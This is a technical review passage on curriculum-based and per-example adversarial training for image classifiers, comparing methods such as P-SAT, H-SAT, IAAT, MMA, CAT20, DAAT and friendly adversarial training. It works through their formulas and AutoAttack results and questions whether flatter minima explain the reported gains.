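A radius schedule gives every image the same radius at a given epoch, although a change of 4/255 may leave one image easy to classify and push another far into a wrong class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) instead limits the difficulty of each attacked image. The 2021 revision, *SAT* (smooth adversarial training), presents this as a general formula for curricula. It argues that capping difficulty leads training to flatter minima, which should generalise better.

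### One formula for many curricula

The curriculum loss is the adversarial loss with one extra condition:

$$L_{\psi,\varepsilon}(x,\lambda) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(x+\delta) \le \lambda$$

Here ψ is the difficulty measure and λ is the cap. The attack still maximizes the loss within the radius, but only over images whose difficulty ψ is at most λ. λ increases during training until the cap excludes no images, and from then on the curriculum loss equals the ordinary adversarial loss.

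Sitawarin and colleagues show that most earlier curricula fit this formula:

| Method | Difficulty measure | How the method keeps to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Radius schedule | Largest change to any pixel | Projects onto a smaller radius |
| DAT | FOSC with its sign reversed | Stops the attack |
| IAAT and CAT20 | Top wrong-class probability minus true-class probability, with λ fixed at 0 | Gives each image its own radius |
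| H-SAT | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Attacks only part of the batch |
| P-SAT | Same probability difference as IAAT and CAT20, with λ rising from 0 to 1 | Stops the attack |

For DAT, difficulty is the negative of FOSC, because FOSC falls as an attack gets stronger. The cap on difficulty rises from −0.5 to 0. CAT18 doesn't fit this approach because it limits the number of PGD steps, which is not a property of the attacked image.

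With the two new methods, H-SAT and P-SAT, the average perturbation size on CIFAR-10 grew during training, although the maximum stayed at 8/255. The rising cap lets attacks go further, and a more robust model also needs a larger perturbation to reach the same difficulty. A cap on difficulty thus works partly like a radius schedule that adapts to the model.

### H-SAT: a cap on curvature

H-SAT's curriculum scores each attacked image by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of that image's loss with respect to the weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of the average loss can't exceed the average of these scores, so keeping the scores low also limits the curvature of the whole training loss.

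Computing the exact eigenvalue for every image at every PGD step would take too long, so H-SAT estimates it from a small change in the weights. Let $g$ be the direction of the gradient with respect to the weights, scaled to length 1. Moving the weights a distance α along $g$ changes the loss by

$$L(\theta+\alpha g) - L(\theta) \approx \alpha\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\, g^\top H g$$

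Subtracting the slope term and multiplying by $2/\alpha^2$ leaves $g^\top H g$, the curvature along $g$. This is a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue. The published formulas divide by α only once and leave $L(\theta)$ outside the division, which doesn't follow from this expansion.

Sitawarin and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which adds the slope term instead of subtracting it. Before rescaling, it equals about $2\alpha\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2 + \tfrac12\alpha^2 g^\top H g$. They set α to 1% of the gradient's length, which makes the two terms equal when the curvature is 400. For images with lower curvature, the estimate depends more on the gradient than on the curvature it is meant to measure.

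A further shortcut replaces each image's gradient with the average gradient of a group of 32 images. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.65 with the exact eigenvalues, where 1 would mean the same order.

The estimates vary so much between models and datasets that a fixed threshold would need constant retuning. H-SAT therefore uses λ as the share of the batch to perturb. At each PGD step, it perturbs only the images with the lowest estimates, for example 38 out of 128 at λ = 0.3. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives standard adversarial training. H-SAT takes about 50% more computing time than standard adversarial training.

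Curvature is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge. Logistic regression shows why. If the model gives the true class a probability $p$, the largest eigenvalue for an image $x$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\|x\|_2^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$. An image the model gets badly wrong therefore scores as low as one it gets confidently right, and H-SAT would keep attacking both.

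*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary training. In flat regions of the loss, loss values and gradients both become too small to separate easy images from hard ones. The paper instead ranks images by how much a small adversarial perturbation raises their loss.

H-SAT's measure also leaves out part of the roughness that motivated it. It computes the Hessian with the attacked image held fixed, so it ignores the jumps in the worst-case image that underlie Liu and colleagues' bound. Where such a jump makes the gradient discontinuous, the adversarial loss has no Hessian.

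### P-SAT: a cap on confident mistakes

P-SAT measures difficulty from the model's output probabilities $f(x)$:

$$\psi_P(x) = \max_{j \ne y} f(x)_j - f(x)_y$$

This probability gap is close to −1 when the model is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong. At 0, the true class ties with the most likely wrong class, so the image lies on the decision boundary. If the true class has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely wrong class has 0.3, the gap is −0.3.

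For each batch, P-SAT works as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the radius to every image.
2. Compute each image's probability gap.
3. Move the images whose gap is at most λ by one PGD step, and leave the others where they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the PGD steps run out, which is after ten steps for the CIFAR sets.
5. Update the weights using the resulting images.

Because the check comes before each attack step, an attack ends just beyond the cap. An image that is already beyond the cap after step 1 gets only the random perturbation. At λ = 0, the model therefore trains on images that have barely crossed the decision boundary and on nearly clean copies of images it already misclassifies. At λ = 1, no attack stops early, and P-SAT becomes standard adversarial training. When attacks do stop early, P-SAT is slightly faster than the standard version.

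The stepwise schedule starts λ at 0 and raises it by 1/3 three times, at epochs 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for the small CIFAR network and at epochs 30, 40 and 50 for the wide one. A linear alternative for P-SAT raises λ from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70.

### Why stopping at the cap is exact with two classes

PGD has no built-in way to respect a limit on the probability gap. With two classes, however, Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping at the cap solves the capped problem. If the true class has probability $p$, the wrong class has $1-p$, and the condition on the gap turns into a condition on the loss:

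$$(1-p) - p \le \lambda \;\iff\; p \ge \frac{1-\lambda}{2} \;\iff\; -\log p \le -\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The left side of the last inequality is the cross-entropy loss. Writing γ for the right side, the curriculum loss becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \min\{L(\theta, x+\delta, y),\, \gamma\}$$

If no perturbation within the radius raises the loss to γ, the cap has no effect and PGD runs as usual. If some perturbation does, the maximum of the capped loss is γ, and every perturbation that reaches γ attains it, so PGD can stop at the first one it finds.

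| λ | True-class probability at the cap | Highest loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 33% | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 2/3 | 17% | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0% | Unlimited |

The stepwise schedule therefore raises the limit modestly twice and then removes it altogether.

The proof concerns only the value of the loss, so it gives no basis for choosing between two perturbations that have the same loss but produce different weight updates. In practice, the last PGD step also overshoots γ, and PGD may fail to find a perturbation that reaches γ.

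With more than two classes, capping the gap no longer caps the loss. Suppose λ = 0 and one perturbation gives the true class and a single wrong class a probability of 0.49 each. This perturbation is at the cap, and its loss is 0.71. Another perturbation that gives the true class and two wrong classes a probability of 0.3 each is also at the cap, but its loss is 1.20. An attack that reaches the first perturbation stops there and misses the harder one, although the cap allows both.

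The limit on the loss becomes $-\log\big(\max_{j\ne y} f(x+\delta)_j - \lambda\big)$ whenever the expression in brackets is positive, and it changes with the perturbation. P-SAT treats the limit as fixed when it computes the PGD gradient, then checks the gap again after each step. Sitawarin and colleagues present this as a heuristic. All their image datasets have at least ten classes, so the proof does not cover any of their experiments.

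### Results under AutoAttack

The table compares standard adversarial training with both methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The small CIFAR network is a PreActResNet-20, the wide one is a WideResNet-34-10, and the Imagenette network is a ResNet-34.

| Data and radius | Standard | H-SAT | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, 8/255 | 80.67% / 45.19% | 81.85% / 44.88% | 83.99% / 44.54% |
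| CIFAR-10, wide, 8/255 | 86.18% / 49.72% | 85.56% / 47.25% | 86.84% / 50.75% |
| CIFAR-100, small, 8/255 | 51.76% / 21.93% | 56.64% / 22.25% | 57.90% / 22.93% |
| CIFAR-100, wide, 8/255 | 60.77% / 24.54% | 61.33% / 25.43% | 62.95% / 24.56% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 16/255 | 63.66% / 23.78% | 64.27% / 23.19% | 66.99% / 22.42% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 24/255 | 41.68% / 15.21% | 49.85% / 13.35% | 52.58% / 12.24% |
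| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.10% / 28.00% | 69.10% / 35.45% | 72.20% / 31.25% |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.55% / 21.05% | 47.50% / 27.75% | 62.15% / 20.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.07% / 85.47% | 99.01% / 80.71% | 99.16% / 92.00% |
| MNIST, 0.45 | 11.22% / 11.22% | 98.35% / 54.10% | 97.87% / 58.50% |

At 8/255, P-SAT mainly improved clean accuracy. On the small network, clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.0 on CIFAR-100. On the wide network, the clean gains were only 0.7 and 2.2 points. H-SAT was less reliable, and on CIFAR-10 with the wide network it lowered both clean and robust accuracy. In their 2021 presentation, Sitawarin and colleagues call the CIFAR improvement "minor but consistent", which fits P-SAT's clean accuracy but not H-SAT or robust accuracy.

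The differences in robust accuracy are too small to support much of a conclusion. The results give one figure per method and setting, and Pang and colleagues found that a small change in weight decay could have a far larger effect. Sitawarin and colleagues also adjusted the schedule for λ to the setting, moving the increases earlier on the wide network because that worked better, while standard training has no such schedule to tune.

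Sitawarin and colleagues say that the benefit of capping grows with the radius, because attacks at a small radius rarely need it. On CIFAR-10, this is true only of clean accuracy. P-SAT's gain in clean accuracy rose from 3.3 points at a radius of 16/255 to 10.9 at 24/255, but its drop in robust accuracy also grew, from 1.4 points to 3.0. They base their conclusion on the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which treats a point of either as equally valuable.

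The largest gains on photographs were on Imagenette. At 16/255, P-SAT raised clean accuracy by 23 points and robust accuracy by 3, while H-SAT raised them by 20 and 7. But the standard model was weak here, and TRADES reached 78.05% clean accuracy, though with only 8.90% robust accuracy. DAT also beat the standard model, so any easier start to training would probably produce much of the gain.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.45, P-SAT and H-SAT both avoided the collapse of standard training, but DAT was more robust than either. Shaeiri and colleagues succeeded at 0.4 just by raising the radius gradually. Preventing this collapse therefore doesn't require a cap on curvature or on the probability gap.

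No independent replication of these results seems to have been published. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) describes the method but leaves it out of its comparisons. It does include friendly adversarial training, which also stops PGD early. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lists that method at 87.72% clean and 43.14% AutoAttack accuracy, against 82.78% and 44.63% for standard training. This looks like P-SAT's result on the small network, with more clean accuracy and slightly less robustness. But the paper also reports 48.21% robust accuracy for standard training of a similar network stopped at its best epoch, so the true drop in robustness may be nearer five points.

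### Do flatter minima explain the gains?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that strong attacks early in training lead to sharp minima, that sharp minima generalise worse, and that a curriculum avoids them by starting with a smoother loss. Flat minima could help because the best weights for test images differ slightly from the best weights for training images, and at a flat minimum this difference barely raises the loss.

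To test this, they tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all eigenvalues, on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. The values changed erratically before epoch 40, when the learning rate fell to a tenth and λ first rose in the stepwise schedule. After that, P-SAT had the lowest values, followed by H-SAT and then standard training. P-SAT was therefore flatter than H-SAT, even though H-SAT was designed to control curvature. The measurements show that the curricula reached flatter minima, but not that the strength of the earliest attacks caused the difference. Liu and colleagues' Hessian measurements don't show this either, because they compared models with different final radii, not different orders of attack.

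It is also unclear why P-SAT's cap should flatten the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues point to a link between the probability gap and smoothness in logistic regression. There, the curvature for an image is

$$p(1-p)\,\|x\|_2^2 = \frac{1-\psi_P^2}{4}\,\|x\|_2^2$$

For an image of a given size, the curvature is largest at $\psi_P = 0$. P-SAT starts with λ = 0, so it allows images with the highest curvature from the first epoch. In logistic regression, only a cap below zero would limit curvature. Deep networks may behave differently, but the logistic model gives no reason to expect P-SAT to find flatter minima.

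The link from flatness to generalisation is weaker still. Over the last 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images:

| Training | Flatness by Hessian | Generalisation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| P-SAT | Flattest | 2.33 ± 0.24 |
| H-SAT | Second | 2.08 ± 0.21 |
| Standard | Sharpest | 2.42 ± 0.18 |

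They write that the gaps follow the same order as the flatness, but H-SAT had a smaller gap than P-SAT. The 95% intervals overlap for every pair, and P-SAT's gap is almost the same as standard training's. All three gaps are much smaller than the gap of about 50 points in Yang and colleagues' network. Here, better generalisation could have added at most two or three points of robust accuracy. On the small CIFAR-10 network, P-SAT had slightly lower robust accuracy than standard training, so there was no gain to attribute to flatness.

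Hessian eigenvalues are a questionable measure of flatness because rescaling the weights can change them without changing the model's outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) proves this for ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ leaves every output the same, but it divides the curvature in the first layer's weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the curvature in the second layer's by $\alpha^2$.

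A network with one weight in each of two layers, an input of 1 and a target output of 1 makes this concrete. For positive weights, the squared-error loss is

$$L = \tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2 - 1)^2$$

Its minima lie where $\theta_1\theta_2 = 1$, and the largest eigenvalue there is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both networks give the same output for every input, so sharpness in this sense can't by itself determine how well a model generalises.

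*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across its adversarially trained models. This suggests that the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to robustness in practice, even though training doesn't rescale weights arbitrarily. Rescaling one CIFAR-10 model changed its largest eigenvalue from 1990 to 505 or 7936, with no effect on robustness.

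They did find a correlation with a measure that rescaling doesn't affect:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+\nu, x+\delta, y)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here ν is a random change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed share of the length of that layer's weight vector. The measure is the average rise in adversarial loss after such a change, with a new attack on each changed model. Among many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flatter models usually had a lower adversarial loss on test images. Flatness also declined as robust overfitting set in. Methods that seek flat minima improved robustness too, which suggests that flatness is more than a by-product. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that training on softened labels also gives a flatter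 loss than standard training, and cites several studies that link such flatness to a smaller generalisation gap.

This evidence supports the general idea that flatness matters in adversarial training. It has little bearing on P-SAT, whose flatness Sitawarin and colleagues measured only with quantities that change under rescaling.

Research on ordinary training suggests that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling may not predict generalisation reliably. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested such measures, mostly on transformers, and found that sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data unlike the training data. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure unaffected by rescaling and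 reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation, but notes that such measures can differ in how well they predict it. The theory is also limited. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes one approach in which gradient descent with large steps settles only at flat minima, which leads to generalisation bounds in particular models where flat minima also have small weights.

There is better support for the more modest claim that a smoother loss makes training less likely to fail. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The adversarial loss was rougher for these attacks than for the usual kinds, and the roughness coincided with collapses in training, even when the training attack took 20 steps. This fits the MNIST and Imagenette results, where standard training had failed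 or nearly failed.

In their presentation, Sitawarin and colleagues attribute P-SAT's higher clean accuracy on the CIFAR sets to training on easy images, a simpler explanation than smoothness. They use smoothness to explain only failed training and the generalisation gap. While λ is 0, P-SAT barely alters images that the model already misclassifies and stops attacks on the others at the decision boundary. For the first 30 or 40 epochs, the model therefore learns from images much closer to the clean ones than those used in standard adversarial training.

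## Fitting the attack to each training example

P-SAT applies the same cap to every image and removes it by the end of training. Other methods set the attack strength separately for each image and may never use a strong attack on images that can't withstand one. For example, an ambiguous photograph of a bird might turn into a plausible deer within a radius of 8/255. A radius schedule eventually reaches 8/255 and would train the model to call the deer a bird. A per-image method may keep this photograph at 2/255 to the end of training, while using 8/255 for a clear photograph.

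### Stepping the radius up and down

The bird that turns into a deer comes from Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), who argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a fixed radius asks the impossible of images near a class boundary. Their method, IAAT, stores a radius $\varepsilon_i$ for each training image and updates it in every epoch with a fixed step γ:

1. Attack the image with PGD at radius $\varepsilon_i+\gamma$. If the model still gives the right label, the proposed radius is $\varepsilon_i+\gamma$.
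2. Otherwise, attack at $\varepsilon_i$. If the model withstands this, the proposed radius is $\varepsilon_i$.
3. Otherwise, the proposed radius is $\varepsilon_i-\gamma$.
4. Store the average $(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_i + \beta \times$ (proposed radius), and train on an attack at this new radius.

For example, let the stored radius be 6/255, γ = 2/255 and β = 0.5. If the model classifies an image correctly under an attack of radius 8/255, the stored radius rises to 7/255, and if it misclassifies the image at 6/255, the radius falls to 5/255. The radius for an image near the boundary therefore stays close to the largest at which the model still classifies it correctly. IAAT sets no upper limit, so the radius for a clear image can rise well above 8/255. The model trains on unperturbed versions of images that it misclassifies without an attack. The search requires one or two extra attacks per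 image.

An untrained network gets most images wrong, which would quickly shrink every radius. IAAT therefore starts with a warm-up at a fixed radius, usually ten epochs on the CIFAR datasets. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255.

| Data and network | Standard: clean / PGD | IAAT: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% / 42.36% | 87.26% / 41.16% |
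| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.85% / 44.84% | 91.34% / 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% / 19.91% | 63.90% / 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.58% / 25.49% | 68.80% / 24.36% |

A smaller fixed radius would also have raised clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained standard models at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT lay beyond the resulting trade-off curve. This is a better test than a single baseline, although the attack was still PGD. Puzzlingly, on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, accuracy under direct attack rose, but accuracy under attacks computed on another copy of the network fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

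On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss of accuracy against larger attacks is easier to see. The baseline was trained at a fixed radius of 16/255, and the attacks tried to make the model assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class. With a ResNet-50, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and accuracy at 8/255 from 49.11% to 54.63%, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%. A smaller fixed radius would have had a similar effect, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't include one.

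### Training at the boundary itself

*MMA Training* proposes max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which re-estimates each image's margin, its distance to the decision boundary, at every update. The model trains on correctly classified images after applying the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and on misclassified images without perturbation. The loss excludes images whose margin already exceeds a set limit.

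Lowering the loss at the boundary point pushes the boundary away. To see why in one dimension, let $L(\delta,\theta)$ be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class after a perturbation of size δ. The margin $\delta^*$ is where $L$ reaches zero. If the weights change, $L$ must still be zero at the new margin, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\frac{\partial L/\partial\theta}{\partial L/\partial\delta}$$

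$L$ increases with δ at the boundary, so the denominator is positive, and any weight change that lowers $L$ there enlarges the margin. For example, if $L = -1 + 0.25\,\delta$, with δ in brightness levels, the margin is 4 levels, and lowering $L$ by 0.5 increases it to 6. *MMA Training* proves a version of this result for many pixels, though its published formula omits the minus sign.

To find the boundary point, MMA runs PGD at a starting radius and then searches along the straight line from the clean image through the attacked one. The search replaces $L$ with a smoother function, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. This function is zero at $p = 0.5$. With ten classes, the model usually still predicts the true class at that probability, so many of MMA's training examples lie slightly short of the boundary.

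These are weak examples, and a later test suggests that training on them gives too little robustness. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, trained several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-5. MMA reached 87.40% clean accuracy, 54.50% under 20-step PGD and 42.36% under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 82.59%, 55.50% and 50.63%. TRADES was therefore one point more accurate than MMA under PGD, but more than eight points more accurate under AutoAttack.

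### CAT20 and its collapse under AutoAttack

Customized adversarial training, or CAT20, combines a radius for each image with a label for each image. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *CAT*. Every radius starts at zero, and each update attacks the image at $\varepsilon_i+\eta$. The radius grows to that value if the attack fails and stays the same if it succeeds. They use η = 0.005, a little over one brightness level, so an image needs at least seven failed attacks to reach the maximum of 8/255. The same attack supplies the training example, so the rule adds almost no computation. Unlike IAAT's radii, these never shrink, and the radius of an image near the boundary stops growing while it is still small.

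The second component starts from the observation that an image pushed onto the boundary between two classes should get 50% for each, not 100% for its original class. CAT20 therefore softens the label as the radius grows:

$$\tilde y_i = (1-c\,\varepsilon_i)\,y_i + c\,\varepsilon_i\,u$$

Here $y_i$ assigns all the probability to the true class, and $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. Cheng and colleagues use $c = 10$. The target probability for the true class is 100% at a radius of zero. At a radius of 8/255, it averages about 72%, and each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes averages about 3%.

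CAT20 reported 93.48% clean accuracy and 73.38% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had 95.93% clean accuracy, so the trade-off had almost disappeared. CAT20's robust accuracy nearly matched the leaderboard's best AutoAttack result without extra data, though it was measured only with PGD.

The result did not hold under stronger attacks, and two separate tests found CAT20 much less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and measured 0% robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, compared with 85.47% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 21.69% and 45.19%. Ye and colleagues later ran another developer's implementation on their WideResNet-28-5 and measured 93.31% clean accuracy, 66.11% under PGD and 16.76% under AutoAttack.

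Cheng and colleagues had looked for gradient masking, but their checks were unsuited to finding it:

- They raised the number of PGD steps from 10 to 500, which cost about two points of accuracy. Extra steps don't help much if the gradient itself misleads.
- They attacked the model with images computed on ordinarily trained networks, and it classified 88.66% correctly. Attacks of this kind are weak, and Mądry and colleagues' network also looked almost immune to one.
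- They plotted the loss around an image and found it low and smooth, but a masked loss can look like this too.

Their results also included two warning signs: accuracy hardly fell as the test radius grew, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 61.88%, more than 11 points below the accuracy under PGD.

Label smoothing, or training on softened labels, is the most likely cause. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests on a smaller network, neither the individual radii nor the softened labels alone improved accuracy under PGD much. The large gain appeared only when they combined the two. Without the softened labels, CAT20 is essentially IAAT, whose reported robustness was close to that of standard training.

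There is a plausible mechanism. With $p_j$ and $z_j$ as the probability and raw score of class $j$, the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

If softened labels teach the model to give all the wrong classes similar probabilities, PGD pushes the image towards all of them at once and makes little progress towards any. The Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack's second loss target the strongest wrong class. Both are more successful than PGD, which fits this explanation, though no experiment seems to have isolated the cause.

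Ye and colleagues suggest instead that CAT20's training examples barely cross the boundary and are too weak to prepare a model for AutoAttack. This probably explains only part of CAT20's 49-point drop in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack, because MMA also trains at the boundary, with ordinary labels, and its accuracy fell by only 12 points.

### DAAT: scaling the radius by the overstep

IAAT and CAT20 ask only whether an attack succeeded. Yang and Xu's method, Data-Adaptive Adversarial Training (DAAT), which they motivated with the Gaussian example described earlier, also measures how far the attacked image went into another class. The overstep $s_i$ is the highest class probability minus the probability of the true class. Before computing the probabilities, DAAT divides the raw scores by 2, which makes them less extreme. The radius for the next epoch is

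$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}} = \min\Big\{\varepsilon,\; \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\Big\}$$

where ε is the usual maximum and ρ is the overstep that the trainer is willing to allow. Suppose ε = 8/255 and ρ = 0.1, and an image starts at the full radius.

- The first attack oversteps by $s = 0.4$. The factor is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the radius shrinks to 2/255.
- The next attack, at 2/255, oversteps by only 0.05. The factor is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the radius doubles to 4/255.
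- If the attack at 4/255 oversteps by exactly 0.1, the radius stays there.

If an attack doesn't cross the boundary, $s$ is zero and the factor is unbounded, so the radius jumps back to 8/255. The radius of an image near the boundary can therefore change a lot between epochs. Yang and Xu also tried the rule $\min\{\varepsilon,\,(1-s_i+\rho)\,\varepsilon\}$, which doesn't use the previous radius and would give 5.6/255 after an overstep of 0.4. This rule did worse, perhaps because the previous radius steadies the updates.

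The probabilities behind $s$ come from a separate classifier trained only on clean images. The robust model's own probabilities would be unreliable here because its decision boundary moves during training. Once it has learned to classify the attacked, deer-like image as a bird, its probabilities no longer show that the attack has gone too far, so the rule would enlarge the radius and push the image further into the deer class. A classifier trained on clean images still classifies the image as a deer, which keeps the radius small. This classifier isn't fully independent of the robust model, however, because it uses that model's features, which are shaped by adversarial training.

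Yang and Xu found that a larger ρ generally gave more robustness and less clean accuracy. They raised ρ from 0.05 to 0.2 at epoch 75 and to 0.3 at epoch 90, which adds a small curriculum to the radii of individual examples. Unlike P-SAT, DAAT keeps a limit until the end of training.

The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 at a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after it succeeds, and MART gives extra weight to images that are hard for the model to classify. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, under 20-step PGD and under AutoAttack.

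| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.66% / 47.83% / 43.66% | 92.74% / 54.89% / 51.09% |
| Friendly | 88.26% / 46.52% / 43.28% | 93.53% / 52.98% / 50.63% |
| DAAT | 88.31% / 48.89% / 44.32% | 93.82% / 56.24% / 52.33% |
| TRADES | 81.98% / 53.70% / 49.22% | 88.99% / 57.38% / 50.82% |
| TRADES with DAAT | 83.55% / 54.57% / 49.83% | 90.28% / 58.59% / 50.59% |
| MART | 80.67% / 53.87% / 49.73% | 89.91% / 58.00% / 50.12% |
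| MART with DAAT | 83.87% / 54.02% / 49.82% | 92.16% / 59.68% / 50.66% |

DAAT raised clean accuracy by 1.1 to 3.7 points in all six comparisons with the method it modifies, and AutoAttack accuracy barely changed. This is much stronger evidence than CAT20's, because the gains remain under AutoAttack. However, the comparison with standard training makes DAAT look better than it should. Compared with Pang and colleagues' carefully tuned ResNet-18, DAAT alone gains almost six points of clean accuracy but loses four points of robustness. The result with TRADES is more convincing because its baseline is stronger.

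Some images could also have withstood perturbations larger than the usual radius. When Yang and Xu raised the maximum radius to 1.25ε, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%.

### Stopping the attack just past the boundary

Friendly adversarial training keeps the radius at its full size and limits the number of attack steps instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. Standard training looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. The friendly version looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies by a small margin ρ:

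$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta,x',y) - \min_{k} L(\theta,x',k) \ge \rho$$

In practice, PGD runs until the model misclassifies the image and then takes τ more steps. Suppose the model first misclassifies an image after three of ten steps. With τ = 0, training uses the image from step 3, and with τ = 2 the image from step 5, provided the model keeps misclassifying it. An image that the model never misclassifies goes through all ten steps, and one that it misclassifies before the attack stays unperturbed if τ = 0. Sitawarin and colleagues independently developed early stopping for P-SAT.

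The method produces a curriculum automatically, because PGD needs more steps to fool the model as it grows more robust. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training*, the average number of steps rose through training, with small jumps when the learning rate fell. Stopping early also saves computation. On a ResNet-18, raising τ beyond 2 kept lowering clean accuracy but hardly improved robustness.

The theoretical argument concerns robust error. If the model misclassifies a point, the true class has at most half the probability there, so the cross-entropy loss with base-2 logarithms is at least 1. This holds for every misclassified point, including the one with the lowest loss. The lowest such loss is therefore enough to bound the error, and taking the highest only makes the bound looser. When the attack fails, the method still maximises the loss. The published bound is

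$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,X,Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(\theta,X',Y)\big]$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss plus ρ for misclassified points and the highest loss for correctly classified ones. The argument doesn't need the clean loss in the first term, and the basic method doesn't train on it.

A tighter bound on the current model's error isn't necessarily a better training objective, because correcting the friendly example may leave worse examples within the same radius uncorrected until a later epoch. Yang and Xu object that the method searches for the weakest successful attacks, which carry too little information about the strong ones, and that the model being trained determines when the attack stops.

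Zhang and colleagues reported 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 with a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was two points higher than with standard adversarial training, at about the same robustness. Stopping the attack early also made larger training radii usable. On a ResNet-18, standard adversarial training deteriorated sharply above about 0.06, or 15/255, while friendly adversarial training kept working. When they trained the WideResNet at 16/255 and tested it at 8/255, clean accuracy was 87.00% and PGD accuracy was 49.86%.

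Tests with AutoAttack support Yang and Xu's objection only in part. In their own table, friendly training lowered robustness by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN. With TRADES on the WideResNet-28-5, Ye and colleagues found no loss, and clean accuracy rose from 82.59% to 84.23%. Gowda and colleagues list a larger drop of 1.5 points. Weak examples thus reduced robustness in some settings, but much less than they did with MMA. One likely reason is that friendly training leaves out only the end of successful attacks and still uses the full attack on images that withstand it.

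Yang and Xu add that the friendly examples lay almost entirely on the surface of the permitted region, as in standard training, while DAAT's lay throughout it. This difference may mean little, because they measured distance by the largest change to any pixel. If the attack starts from random noise, at least one of the image's 3,072 values will begin close to the limit.

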